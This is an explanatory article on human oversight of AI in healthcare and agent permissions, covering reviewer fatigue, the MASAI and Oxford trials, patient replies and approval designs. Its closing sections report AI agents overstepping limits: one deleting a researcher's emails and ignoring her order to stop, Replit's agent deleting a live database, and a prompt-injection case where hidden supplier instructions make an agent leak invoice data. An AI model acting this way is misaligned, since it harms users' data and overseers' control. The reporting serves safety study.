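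Following every alert is also unsafe. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study in which erroneous alerts increased prescribing errors overall. In another study it cites, clinicians accepted a false computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. As a result, patients in 10% of cases unnecessarily received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

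### Approval in 1.2 seconds

Human review at the US health insurer Cigna seems to have become little more than a formality. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes how the process worked. Cigna's software checked whether the company accepted each test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, a company doctor signed off on the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

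At the reported 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take Cigna's doctors 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each. Nobody can open a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could not have been checking whether the software was right about each patient. Cigna disputed the reporting and said that the system only matched codes, used no AI and helped it to pay doctors faster. Whether the software counts as AI makes little difference to the review, because doctors could not check a more sophisticated system's decisions in 1.2 seconds either.

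Even a very sceptical doctor couldn't have found a mistake at that speed, so automation bias probably isn't the main explanation here, and a traffic light or a warning wouldn't have helped. The doctors needed fewer cases, or a process that made them open each one.

### Why a Swedish screening trial turned out differently

In ordinary breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce this work. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and that one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 while two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which ran the trial.

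*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results in *The Lancet*. The trial randomised 105,934 women (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026). Its main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives the sensitivity figures in the table, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates.

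| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (%) | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Sensitivity in women with extremely dense breasts (%) | 71.1 | 60.0 |
| Specificity (%) | 98.5 | 98.5 |

With AI support, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and they found more cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (about 82 women compared with 93), but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening on this measure, within a margin the researchers had set in advance, but did not show that it was better.

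The most important difference from Cigna may be that a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and the AI decided only whether a second radiologist would too. In a study of past screening data from Norway, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its highest score, 10, to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. About one in eight of these cancers would have gone to only one radiologist. If nobody had looked at mammograms scoring below 10, a screening service would probably have missed most of those cancers.

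The radiologists also had the same evidence as the AI, so they could look at the breast tissue and disagree with a mark on the screen, whereas a Cigna doctor signing 50 denials at once saw no medical evidence. The unchanged specificity suggests that the radiologists didn't recall every woman whose mammogram the AI had marked. Swedish researchers also had a control group and followed the women long enough to discover missed cancers. An insurer may learn about a wrong denial only if the patient appeals, and until then the denial saves it money.

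None of these explanations comes from an experiment that changed one feature at a time. Reading images is also a more uniform task than reviewing chatbot conversations, so a clinic shouldn't expect the 44% reduction in review work seen in MASAI. But it could copy the design by keeping a human reviewer on every case and using the AI to decide which cases need a second.

### Routing cases around a tired reviewer

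The usual methods for learning to defer treat a reviewer as equally accurate all day. Zhang and colleagues replace this assumption with a fatigue curve. Let ρ be the number of cases the reviewer has already handled in a session of L cases. Her accuracy is

$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases} w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat{\rho}L}\right)^2 & \text{while } \rho \le \hat{\rho}L,\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\bar{\rho}L)}} & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

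The first line describes a short warm-up, in which her accuracy rises from w<sub>0</sub> to a peak when a fraction ρ̂ of the session has passed. The second describes the decline towards a minimum, w<sub>base</sub>. The decline is fastest when a fraction ρ̄ of the session has passed, and k sets how steep it is.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' sample curves, the reviewer's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to almost 100% and then falls towards 70%. Suppose she reviews 100 cases in a session and the AI is right on 80% of them. Her average accuracy would be about 81%, so a system that used only her average would give her every case. A system that used the curve would give her about 44 cases, on which she would be right 92% of the time, and leave the rest to the AI. Overall accuracy would rise to about 85%.

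The system can do better still by choosing which cases to give the reviewer. Each handover tires her slightly, so the system should hand over only the cases where the AI is weakest. Zhang and colleagues train a system to do this by trial and error while keeping the number of handovers within set limits. Their system beat four existing methods on four image datasets, including slides of colon tissue.

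All the reviewers in these tests were simulated. They made mistakes at random, regardless of how hard the image was, and never recovered from fatigue during a session. The results show that the method works if people tire roughly as the curve predicts, but they don't show whether clinicians tire that way.

The system in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* learns from the order of past cases and from whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. It doesn't assume a particular curve, so it can also follow someone whose accuracy improves after lunch. Most of the paper's tests used simulated experts too, including one based on a study of radiologists' fatigue over a working week, with the changes exaggerated to make differences between methods easier to see. But the researchers also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled everyday images. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8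 percentage points higher than with a method that ignored time. The last gain could be due to chance, because each person had labelled only 200 images. These people had never worked with the system, so the replay can't show how they would have reacted to it.

In a clinic, the correct answers that the system learns from may arrive weeks late or never, and if it stops sending cases to a tired doctor, it may not detect when she has recovered. Sending her fewer cases also creates a safety problem, because the AI takes over more cases just when human review is weakest. When a patient may have an emergency, the clinic should find another reviewer or give the first one a break. Records of a doctor's accuracy through the day could easily be used to monitor her, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* recommends using them only to route cases.

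### Choosing whether the reviewer sees the AI's answer

A service can also keep the reviewer and change what she sees. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, compare a person's expected error without the AI's answer, r<sub>0</sub>(x), and with it, r<sub>1</sub>(x), for each kind of case x. The value of showing the answer is

$$\text{VoI}(x)=r_0(x)-r_1(x).$$

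The system should show reviewers the AI's answer on the kinds of cases where it lowers their error rate and hide it where it raises the rate. If the answer cuts errors from 30% to 12% on one kind of case, showing it is worth 18 percentage points, but if it raises errors from 10% to 15% on another, the system should hide it. If the system can show only a limited number of answers, it should start with the cases where they help most, as it would with a limit on handovers. Showing the answer whenever a case looks difficult can increase errors, because the AI may be misleading on those cases.

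Giacchetta and colleagues first tested showing the AI's answer selectively, using decisions that people had already made. When sorting genuine emails from fraudulent ones, people were correct about 79% of the time without the AI's answer and 76% when they always saw it. Showing it selectively raised accuracy to about 81%. On blurry images, always showing the AI's suggestions raised accuracy from 77% to 85%, and selective display added only about one more point.

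They then ran two studies in which 545 real participants each classified 20 emails or images, not medical cases. For some participants, the system chose when to show the AI's answer, while others decided when to ask for it. On images, accuracy was 80% when the system chose and 77% when participants chose. On emails, there was no significant difference (82% and 83%).

People may have ignored useful advice because they hadn't asked for it. On emails where the system was set to show the AI's answer, participants followed it 85% of the time when it appeared automatically and 96% of the time when they had requested it. If they had always followed the answers shown, their accuracy would have been 85%. A service designed to prevent automation bias can therefore lead people to rely too little on the AI.

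It is harder to hide the AI's answer when the reviewer's job is to check that answer, because a doctor who has to approve a draft message must read it at some point. The system could first show her the patient's own words and ask for her view on the urgency and next step, then show her the draft. This takes longer, and her first opinion won't always be better than the AI's, since doctors' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better. A clinic could try the method on a random half of its cases and compare the results before adopting it.

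### Checks an operator can run

The most direct way to check human review is to plant cases that contain a known mistake and count how many the reviewers catch. The mistakes should resemble those the AI makes, such as a missing danger sign or a symptom that the summary wrongly lists as absent. Very easy tests are almost useless. In the image data behind *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, nine people passed the official attention checks although their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. An operator should therefore spread planted cases over the whole shift and compare early results with late ones. The operator also needs enough planted cases, because a reviewer who catches 18 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere between about 68% and 99%. The software must stop planted cases from reaching a patient or a pharmacy.

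Time per review is easier to measure, because the software can record it automatically. If a transcript takes four minutes to read, an approval after 15 seconds means the reviewer didn't read it. An average can hide such approvals. Nine reviews of ten seconds and one of 28 and a half minutes average three minutes each, so the operator should look at the shortest reviews separately. A long review proves little, since the reviewer may have left the case open while doing something else. A minimum time would encourage reviewers to do that, so review time works better as a reason to look at someone's workload than as a target.

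For the third check, a second reviewer decides a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose two such independent reviewers agree on 85% of cases, but reviewers who see the AI's answer first accept it 99% of the time. The AI may be excellent, or the reviewers who see its answer may be deferring to it. The operator can find out which by having specialists examine the cases where the independent reviewers disagreed with the AI.

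Agreement between reviewers also needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If two reviewers each approve 95% of cases without reading any, they will still agree about 90% of the time.

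## Returning a reviewed decision to the user

However carefully a doctor reviews a case, the patient still has to read the reply, understand it and act on it. A trial from Oxford, in which no doctor took part in the conversations, shows how easily a right answer can fail to get from a chatbot to its user.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in medical scenarios. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups used a chatbot. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group produced 600 answers.

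The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three chatbots.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right level of care (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8 | 55.5 |
| People using one of these chatbots | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

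Accuracy in naming the illness fell from about 95% for the chatbots alone to under 34.5% for participants using them. Accuracy in choosing the level of care, which matters more for safety, fell less, from an average of 56.3% to about 43%. Even if every user had reported every symptom and followed every recommendation, many would still have chosen the wrong level of care.

### What users left out and what they didn't use

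The chatbots named a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, about 69% on average. Accuracy therefore fell by about 26 percentage points before the chatbot made a correct suggestion, and by at least another 34 between that suggestion and the user's final answer.

Part of the first loss came from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out symptoms the chatbot needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and so got narrow answers. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one got advice to lie down in a dark room while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* separates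 these human factors from the model's own failures. Patients can learn to give more detail, but they can't prevent a chatbot from answering similar messages differently.

The second loss happened after the chatbot had made a correct suggestion. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right, and users listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right. Users were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The final answers don't show how many users misread a correct suggestion and how many understood it but rejected it. Two users seem to have trusted the chatbot partly because it sounded human, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

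The data are from autumn 2024, and all three models are now old. Participants imagined their symptoms, without the pain or fear of a real emergency. Newer models may ask better questions, but a company should test this with real people. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, 60.7% of answers included a relevant condition, but the results for each scenario did not predict how well real people did on it.

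Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues for teaching the public how to use these tools, which could reduce the first loss. The second loss depends more on the reply. A handover has an advantage here because the doctor has already chosen among the possibilities, so the patient doesn't have to.

### What the reply should contain

A reply that returns a decision needs six things:

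- The decision: what the professional concluded, in the first sentence.
- One reason: enough for the patient to see why it applies to her.
- The next action: what to do and by when.
- Safety-netting: the changes to watch for and what to do about each.
- Who decided: a named professional, or a plain statement that no professional has looked.
- How to reach them: a number or address that someone answers.

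Suppose the doctor reviewing the woman with the new headache asks the question the chatbot missed, and she replies that she does see zigzag lines before the pain starts. The doctor decides that she should stop her contraceptive pill. An overloaded reply might read:

> I'm sorry you've been having headaches. A clinician has reviewed your case. Headaches can have many causes, but the zigzag lines you describe may suggest migraine with aura. Some studies associate this with a higher risk of ischaemic stroke in people using combined hormonal contraception, although the absolute risk remains low. You could consider stopping your pill, switching to a progestogen-only pill, an implant, an injection or a coil, or discussing these options with a healthcare provider. Meanwhile, it may help to keep a headache diary, drink more water, limit caffeine, reduce screen time and take paracetamol or ibuprofen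 as directed. It would also be sensible to have your blood pressure checked, and to seek medical attention if your symptoms persist, worsen or concern you.

Almost everything in it is true, but she could read it twice and keep taking the pill. A better reply would be:

> Stop taking your contraceptive pill today. The zigzag lines you see before your headaches mean that this pill raises your risk of a stroke. Come to the clinic tomorrow at 10:20. We will check your blood pressure and help you choose another contraceptive. Use condoms in the meantime. Call an ambulance immediately if a headache comes on suddenly and is the worst of your life, or if you have weakness, confusion, trouble speaking, loss of vision, or a fever with a stiff neck. Phone us the same day if your headaches get worse or you notice anything new. Dr Shah made this decision after reading your chat. You can reach her team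 on 555-0142 at any time.

The second reply replaces the list of causes and the general tips with an appointment, the danger signs, a name and a phone number, and is about a quarter shorter.

The name matters because patients often can't tell who wrote a message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Yan and colleagues in which patients couldn't distinguish human from AI replies for 76% of messages. Being open about AI seems to do little harm. Cavalier and colleagues surveyed 1,455 people and found that their satisfaction fell only slightly when they learned that AI had helped to write a reply, and that they preferred the shortest disclosure. Putting a doctor's name on a message she hasn't read would be much worse, because the patient would trust a review that never took place.

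### Safety-netting

*Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* distinguishes safety-netting advice, which has the form "if x happens then do y", from a follow-up appointment that goes ahead whatever happens. Roger Neighbour, who first described the method in 1987, had general practitioners ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then. Dr Shah isn't ready to send the reply if she can't say how she will know if she is wrong.

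*Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) draws on 95 documents to make 15 recommendations. Doctors should explain any uncertainty, name the specific symptom changes that matter, give patients something to reread and check that they have understood. They should also invite patients to come back even if their symptoms haven't changed, since patients fear doctors will see them as time-wasters. The advice is sensible, but most of it is untested. Only two of the 64 research articles behind it were randomised trials, and more than half were qualitative.

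Human doctors often leave out safety-netting. In *Safety netting advice for respiratory tract infections in out-of-hours primary care*, an analysis of 77 recorded consultations, doctors gave full advice in 26, limited advice in 33 and none in 18. They gave full advice in 71% of consultations where they prescribed an antibiotic, for immediate or delayed use, but in only 25% of the others. Patients who go home without a prescription arguably need the advice more. Software could help by blocking a reply until someone has filled in the safety-netting section, but it would also have to reject vague entries such as "seek medical attention as appropriate".

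The patient must also be able to check each condition. If that takes equipment, the advice should include what to do without it, as the triage answers about ketones usually did.

### How much a patient can take in

AI systems tend to write too much. For *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT (GPT-5.5). ChatGPT first advised the user to sit down and sip water, then listed a dozen warning signs that call for an ambulance, gave possible causes and ended with several questions. The user needed the questions first, because nobody could choose a level of care without the answers. Hua and colleagues estimate that even 225 words take nearly a minute to read, a long time for someone who feels faint.

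The replies that AI drafts for doctors to send to patients can also be long and hard to read. Hu and colleagues report that Baxter and colleagues found AI replies to be about three times as long as clinicians' replies. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians rated both kinds. They found the AI's replies more empathetic, but these were also longer, more complex and harder to read.

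A doctor's review doesn't necessarily fix this. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians, those with access to AI drafts sent significantly longer replies and spent no less time writing them. However, *Editing with AI* (2025) reports that doctors in India who edited AI answers for cataract patients tried to make them more direct.

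Asking an AI system for plainer language may not help much either. *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language* reports that letters grew from 244 words to 348, while four of five readability scores did not change significantly. These scores mostly measure the length of words and sentences, so they would rate "contraceptive" as difficult without detecting that "at some point" is vague.

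Patients may not object to long replies. In a study by Kim and colleagues that Hu and colleagues include, 30 members of the public were more satisfied with AI replies than with clinicians' shorter ones. But a satisfied patient may still not know what to do, so what patients do next would be better evidence. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mentions one example, in which simpler instructions for going home after prostate surgery were associated with fewer messages from patients and fewer emergency visits.

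Memory is another limit. Patients immediately forget 40–80% of the medical information clinicians tell them, according to *Patients' memory for medical information* (Kessels, 2003). A written reply helps because the patient can reread it. Friedemann Smith and colleagues suggest putting the most important information first and grouping the rest into chunks. They also found that patients don't want doctors to leave out technical details that would help them understand, so a short reply could link to a longer explanation.

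A service should shorten the reply before the doctor approves it, because shortening can change the advice. Hua and colleagues told 11 models to be brief, safe and action-oriented. GPT-5.5 then missed fewer people who needed professional care (5.5% instead of 23.3%), but it more often recommended such care to people who didn't need it or hadn't yet given enough information (56.9% instead of 43.1%). The models were writing new answers rather than shortening a doctor's decision, so the risk in a handover is probably smaller. Still, a doctor who approves a draft, as in the g-AMIE trial, should see the exact words the patient will get.

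### One recommendation or a choice

Researchers disagree about whether too many options make people decide badly. In the best-known experiment, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting stall in a shop. Of the customers who stopped when it had six jams, 30% bought one, compared with 3% when it had 24. But Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) pooled 50 experiments and found that the average effect of having more options was close to zero, with large differences between experiments. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) concluded that a large number of options is more likely to overwhelm people when the options are complex or people don't know what they want. Both situations are common in medicine, though choosing a treatment is very different from choosing jam.

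Well-designed help with a choice works. Stacey and colleagues (2024) reviewed 209 trials of decision aids, which set out the options for a treatment or test with their benefits and harms. People who used them knew more, understood the risks more accurately and were more likely to choose an option that matched their values. Unlike the overloaded reply, which names four contraceptives without explaining any, these aids explain a few options carefully.

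A patient should get one recommendation when one option is clearly better for almost anyone in her position, or when delay is dangerous. If the options are medically close and the best one depends on what she cares about, she should get a choice. The woman with the headache needs both. Dr Shah should recommend stopping the pill, since staying on it carries an avoidable risk of stroke. But the replacement should be the patient's choice, because some women may prefer an implant that lasts for years and others something they can stop themselves. That choice can wait until tomorrow's appointment, when someone can answer her questions.

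She can also refuse the recommendation. If she does, the doctor needs to know, and the AI system shouldn't argue with her or quietly accept it.

### What the AI system may do afterwards

After the doctor has decided, the AI system can explain the decision in simpler words, translate it, repeat the danger signs, move the appointment and send a reminder. It shouldn't change the decision, soften it or add diagnoses the doctor left out. It is sometimes hard to tell when an answer would change the decision. If the woman asks whether she can finish this month's packet first, the question sounds practical, but answering yes would overrule Dr Shah.

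Extra conversation can make a good answer worse. In two of the 30 Oxford conversations that the researchers read closely, the chatbot answered correctly at first and then added wrong suggestions when the user supplied more details.

New symptoms are harder to handle, because the doctor's decision depends on the facts she had. What the system should do depends on what the woman writes:

- "My left arm has gone weak." The system tells her to call an ambulance immediately and alerts the clinic. It doesn't wait for Dr Shah.
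- "I've just had a positive pregnancy test." This could change the plan, so the system hands the case over again, with the earlier decision attached and the new fact at the top.
- "Is the clinic open at lunchtime?" The system answers.

If a message could belong to more than one of these groups, the system should ask a question or hand the case over.

Current models aren't reliable enough to do this sorting alone. Hua and colleagues revealed cases in up to three stages and checked the models' advice at each. With the short instruction, the 11 models averaged 73.9% accuracy at the last stage but got every stage right in only 34.9% of cases. Because each stage was a new message with all the facts so far but none of the model's earlier replies, the test can't show whether a model would stick to its earlier advice for too long. That is the bigger danger after a doctor has approved that advice.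 Fixed rules for the danger signs in Dr Shah's reply would be a useful safeguard.

### When nobody answers, or nobody reads the answer

Guo and colleagues found that patients already complain about delayed replies and difficulty reaching particular clinicians. In *Where is this coming from?* (2026), a study of people seeking information around pregnancy and birth, one participant described "a false sense of accessibility" in the hospital's messaging system. Participants wanted automatic replies with an expected response time, which would be easy to provide and would let patients decide whether they can wait.

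A missing reply can be hard to detect from the records. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system where AI drafted a reply to every patient message, but 80% of the messages never received a response. Many of them may not have needed one, but unless someone has marked which messages do, a missed question looks the same in the records as a thank-you note.

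Each handover therefore needs a named owner and a deadline. For the woman with the headache, who needs a decision today, the procedure could be:

1. When the chatbot hands her case over, it tells her that a doctor will reply by 6 pm, and gives her a number to call if she hears nothing or gets worse.
2. If nobody has opened the case by 4 pm, the software alerts a second doctor.
3. If there is still no decision at 6 pm, she gets a message that no doctor has reviewed her case, with the name of a service that can see her that evening.
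4. If a doctor has replied but the woman hasn't opened the message within an hour, someone phones her.

At the third step, the service may be tempted to send the AI's draft instead. She would then get an unreviewed answer when she expects one from a doctor, and she might stop looking for a doctor's answer.

The fourth step is easy to forget because the service's own work looks finished. Suppose doctors review 970 of 1,000 cases on time and patients open 90% of the replies. The service can report that it met its deadline in 97% of cases, yet 127 patients have not seen a decision. The effort made to reach them should depend on how much harm a missed message could do. For a routine matter such as a mild rash, phoning every patient would be excessive, and one reminder may be enough.

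The woman might also open the message without understanding it, so the service could ask her to reply with what she is going to do. If she writes "OK, I'll stop when I finish the packet", the service can catch the misunderstanding on the first day. If she never writes again, the clinic shouldn't assume her headaches have gone, since she may feel she has already bothered the doctor enough.

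## Everyday decisions: when an assistant acts, asks or leaves the choice to the user

A traveller who wants an earlier flight can decide for himself, without a professional's approval. His assistant only has to work out whether to book the flight, ask him first or leave his ticket alone. He may lose money if it books too readily, but if it asks about every step, he could change the flight faster himself.

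### The value of acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out a rule for this decision. Horvitz's test system at Microsoft Research, LookOut, read the user's emails and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then filled in the appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing, depending on which option had the highest expected value for the user.

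The same rule works for the flight. Let p be the probability that the traveller wants this change on these terms, and B what the change is worth to him after he has paid for it. L is his loss if the assistant makes a change he didn't want, and c is the cost of interrupting him with a question. Compared with doing nothing, the expected values are

$$\text{act: } pB-(1-p)L, \qquad \text{ask: } pB-c.$$

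The second formula assumes that he reads the question and answers it correctly.

The figures in this example are invented. He has asked for an earlier flight without mentioning a price, so say p is 90%. The flight costs $180 more and the time saved is worth $240 to him, so B is $60. Answering a question takes $2 worth of his attention. If the new ticket is refundable, undoing an unwanted change takes $10 worth of trouble. If it is non-refundable, an unwanted change loses him the $180 plus $20 for flying at a time that doesn't suit him, or $200 in total.

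| Option | Refundable ticket | Non-refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Book the flight | $53 | $34 |
| Ask him first | $52 | $52 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |

The assistant should book the refundable ticket and tell him, but ask before buying the non-refundable one. It is equally sure of what he wants in both cases, and the only difference is that a mistake with the non-refundable ticket costs more. In general, acting is better than asking when p is above 1 − c/L, which is 80% for the refundable ticket and 99% for the other. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above c/B, or about 3%. If he had never mentioned changing his flight and there was only a 2% chance that he wanted to, the assistant shouldn't ask.

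How disruptive a question is depends on what the user is doing. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is worse for someone concentrating on another task. If the traveller is giving a talk and an interruption costs him $15, the assistant should book the refundable ticket without asking, but asking is still better for the non-refundable one ($39 compared with $34). LookOut waited before offering help so that the user could finish reading, and it waited longer after a long email. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. A travel assistant could similarly hold the seat without paying, if the airline allows it.

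If there is a 50% chance that the seat will sell before he replies, the value of asking falls to $25, so under the formula the assistant should spend his money on a non-refundable ticket without permission. He could reasonably object even if the flight suited him, because he never agreed to the price. The assistant can avoid this by asking at the start how much extra he would pay and whether the ticket must be refundable. If it hasn't asked, a fixed rule against unapproved non-refundable purchases is safer than a calculation. An AI system's confidence is also usually too imprecise for a 99% threshold, as with the threshold for handing over a medical question.

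### Four ways to give permission

Products mostly rely on simpler arrangements. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 systems in use by April 2026, many of them coding tools. Fifteen asked for approval during a task, 16 let users limit what the agent could access, and 14 let users write rules. None relied on a model alone to decide which actions were safe.

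| Design | Prompts the user sees | Mistakes it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt for each action | One per action | Anything the user approves without reading or understanding |
| Approval of a whole plan | One at the start | Steps that go wrong after approval |
| Rules written beforehand | One for each action under an "ask" rule | Actions under a rule that is too broad, and bad requests the user approves |
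| Automatic approval in a restricted workspace | None until the agent needs something outside | Any damage inside the workspace |

Asking users to approve a plan lets them catch misunderstandings early, such as a trip to the wrong city, but not steps that the agent later carries out wrongly. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use AI agents for tasks such as planning a trip. The most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it took. In one case, the log listed a click on 4 July while the screen showed 9 July selected, so someone who had approved a plan to travel on 4 July would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

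Steps that each look harmless can also add up to something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has little reason to refuse.

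A rule written beforehand protects the user only if software enforces it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her emails anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. To enforce a rule, software has to recognise which actions the rule covers. Yan built a classifier that sorted an agent's tools by what they could do, such as spending money or deleting things, but in a test of "never" rules it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

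A restricted workspace, or sandbox, lets an agent act freely within limits. A coding agent might have one folder, and a travel assistant might have a prepaid card with $200 on it. The limits help only if the damage would have happened outside them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that 42% of the harmful cases they studied reached beyond the project the agent was working on, so more than half stayed within it. Limits can also be too loose from the start. In 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that let the agent change live data during development work.

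Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user has reviewed them all at the end. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. This replaces many prompts with one review, but it can't help with actions that take effect outside the computer, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read.

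### How people tire of approving

The same researchers analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, typically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs any code hidden inside the file.

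Errors by the AI model played a part in 168 of the 290 reports, and failures of the software around it, including its safeguards, played a part in 218, so users shouldn't get most of the blame. The reports can't show how often agents cause harm, because few people write a public report when an agent works properly, and 83 of the reports described a weakness that hadn't demonstrably hurt anyone.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Only 48% said they read requests carefully. About a third skimmed them, a fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that working with an agent lost its point when "every 10 seconds I have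 to click something". People may be reluctant to admit carelessness, so these figures could understate it.

But 77% of the practitioners surveyed said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges. An assistant that asked only about actions like these would use their attention better. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for prompts from the coding agent Claude Code. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, just as a high override rate for drug alerts doesn't.

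Better wording can help people who do read the prompt. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, compared with 32.5% for those who saw the instructions and a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% for those who got the same facts with a summary of what the action would do. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. People who saw the summary also took about twice as long as those who saw the conventional prompt, and approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests (86% compared with 92%).

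Real users see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, so they are probably less alert. Still, prompts are easy to improve. Instead of "Confirm change?", the traveller could see "Pay $180 more for the 14:10 flight? You can't get this money back."

### When users write the rules

Rules written beforehand ought to reduce prompts and leave users more attention for those that remain. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including emails and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

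One group had to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model approved some actions and passed the others to the user. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| Result | Approving every action | Review by a model | Own rules |
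|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that users or rules blocked (%) | 59.6 | 53.9 | 39.6 |
| Approval rate when a prompt asked about such an action (%) | 40.3 | 46.1 | 66.8 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |

People who set their own rules saw about 40% fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but they blocked the fewest actions beyond the task. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead in their group, users approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Most of the rules, 114 of 140, were "ask", which left the decision for later. For private information, "never" would have blocked the two unnecessary actions without blocking any useful ones, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". That was understandable, since they couldn't have known this when they set the rule.

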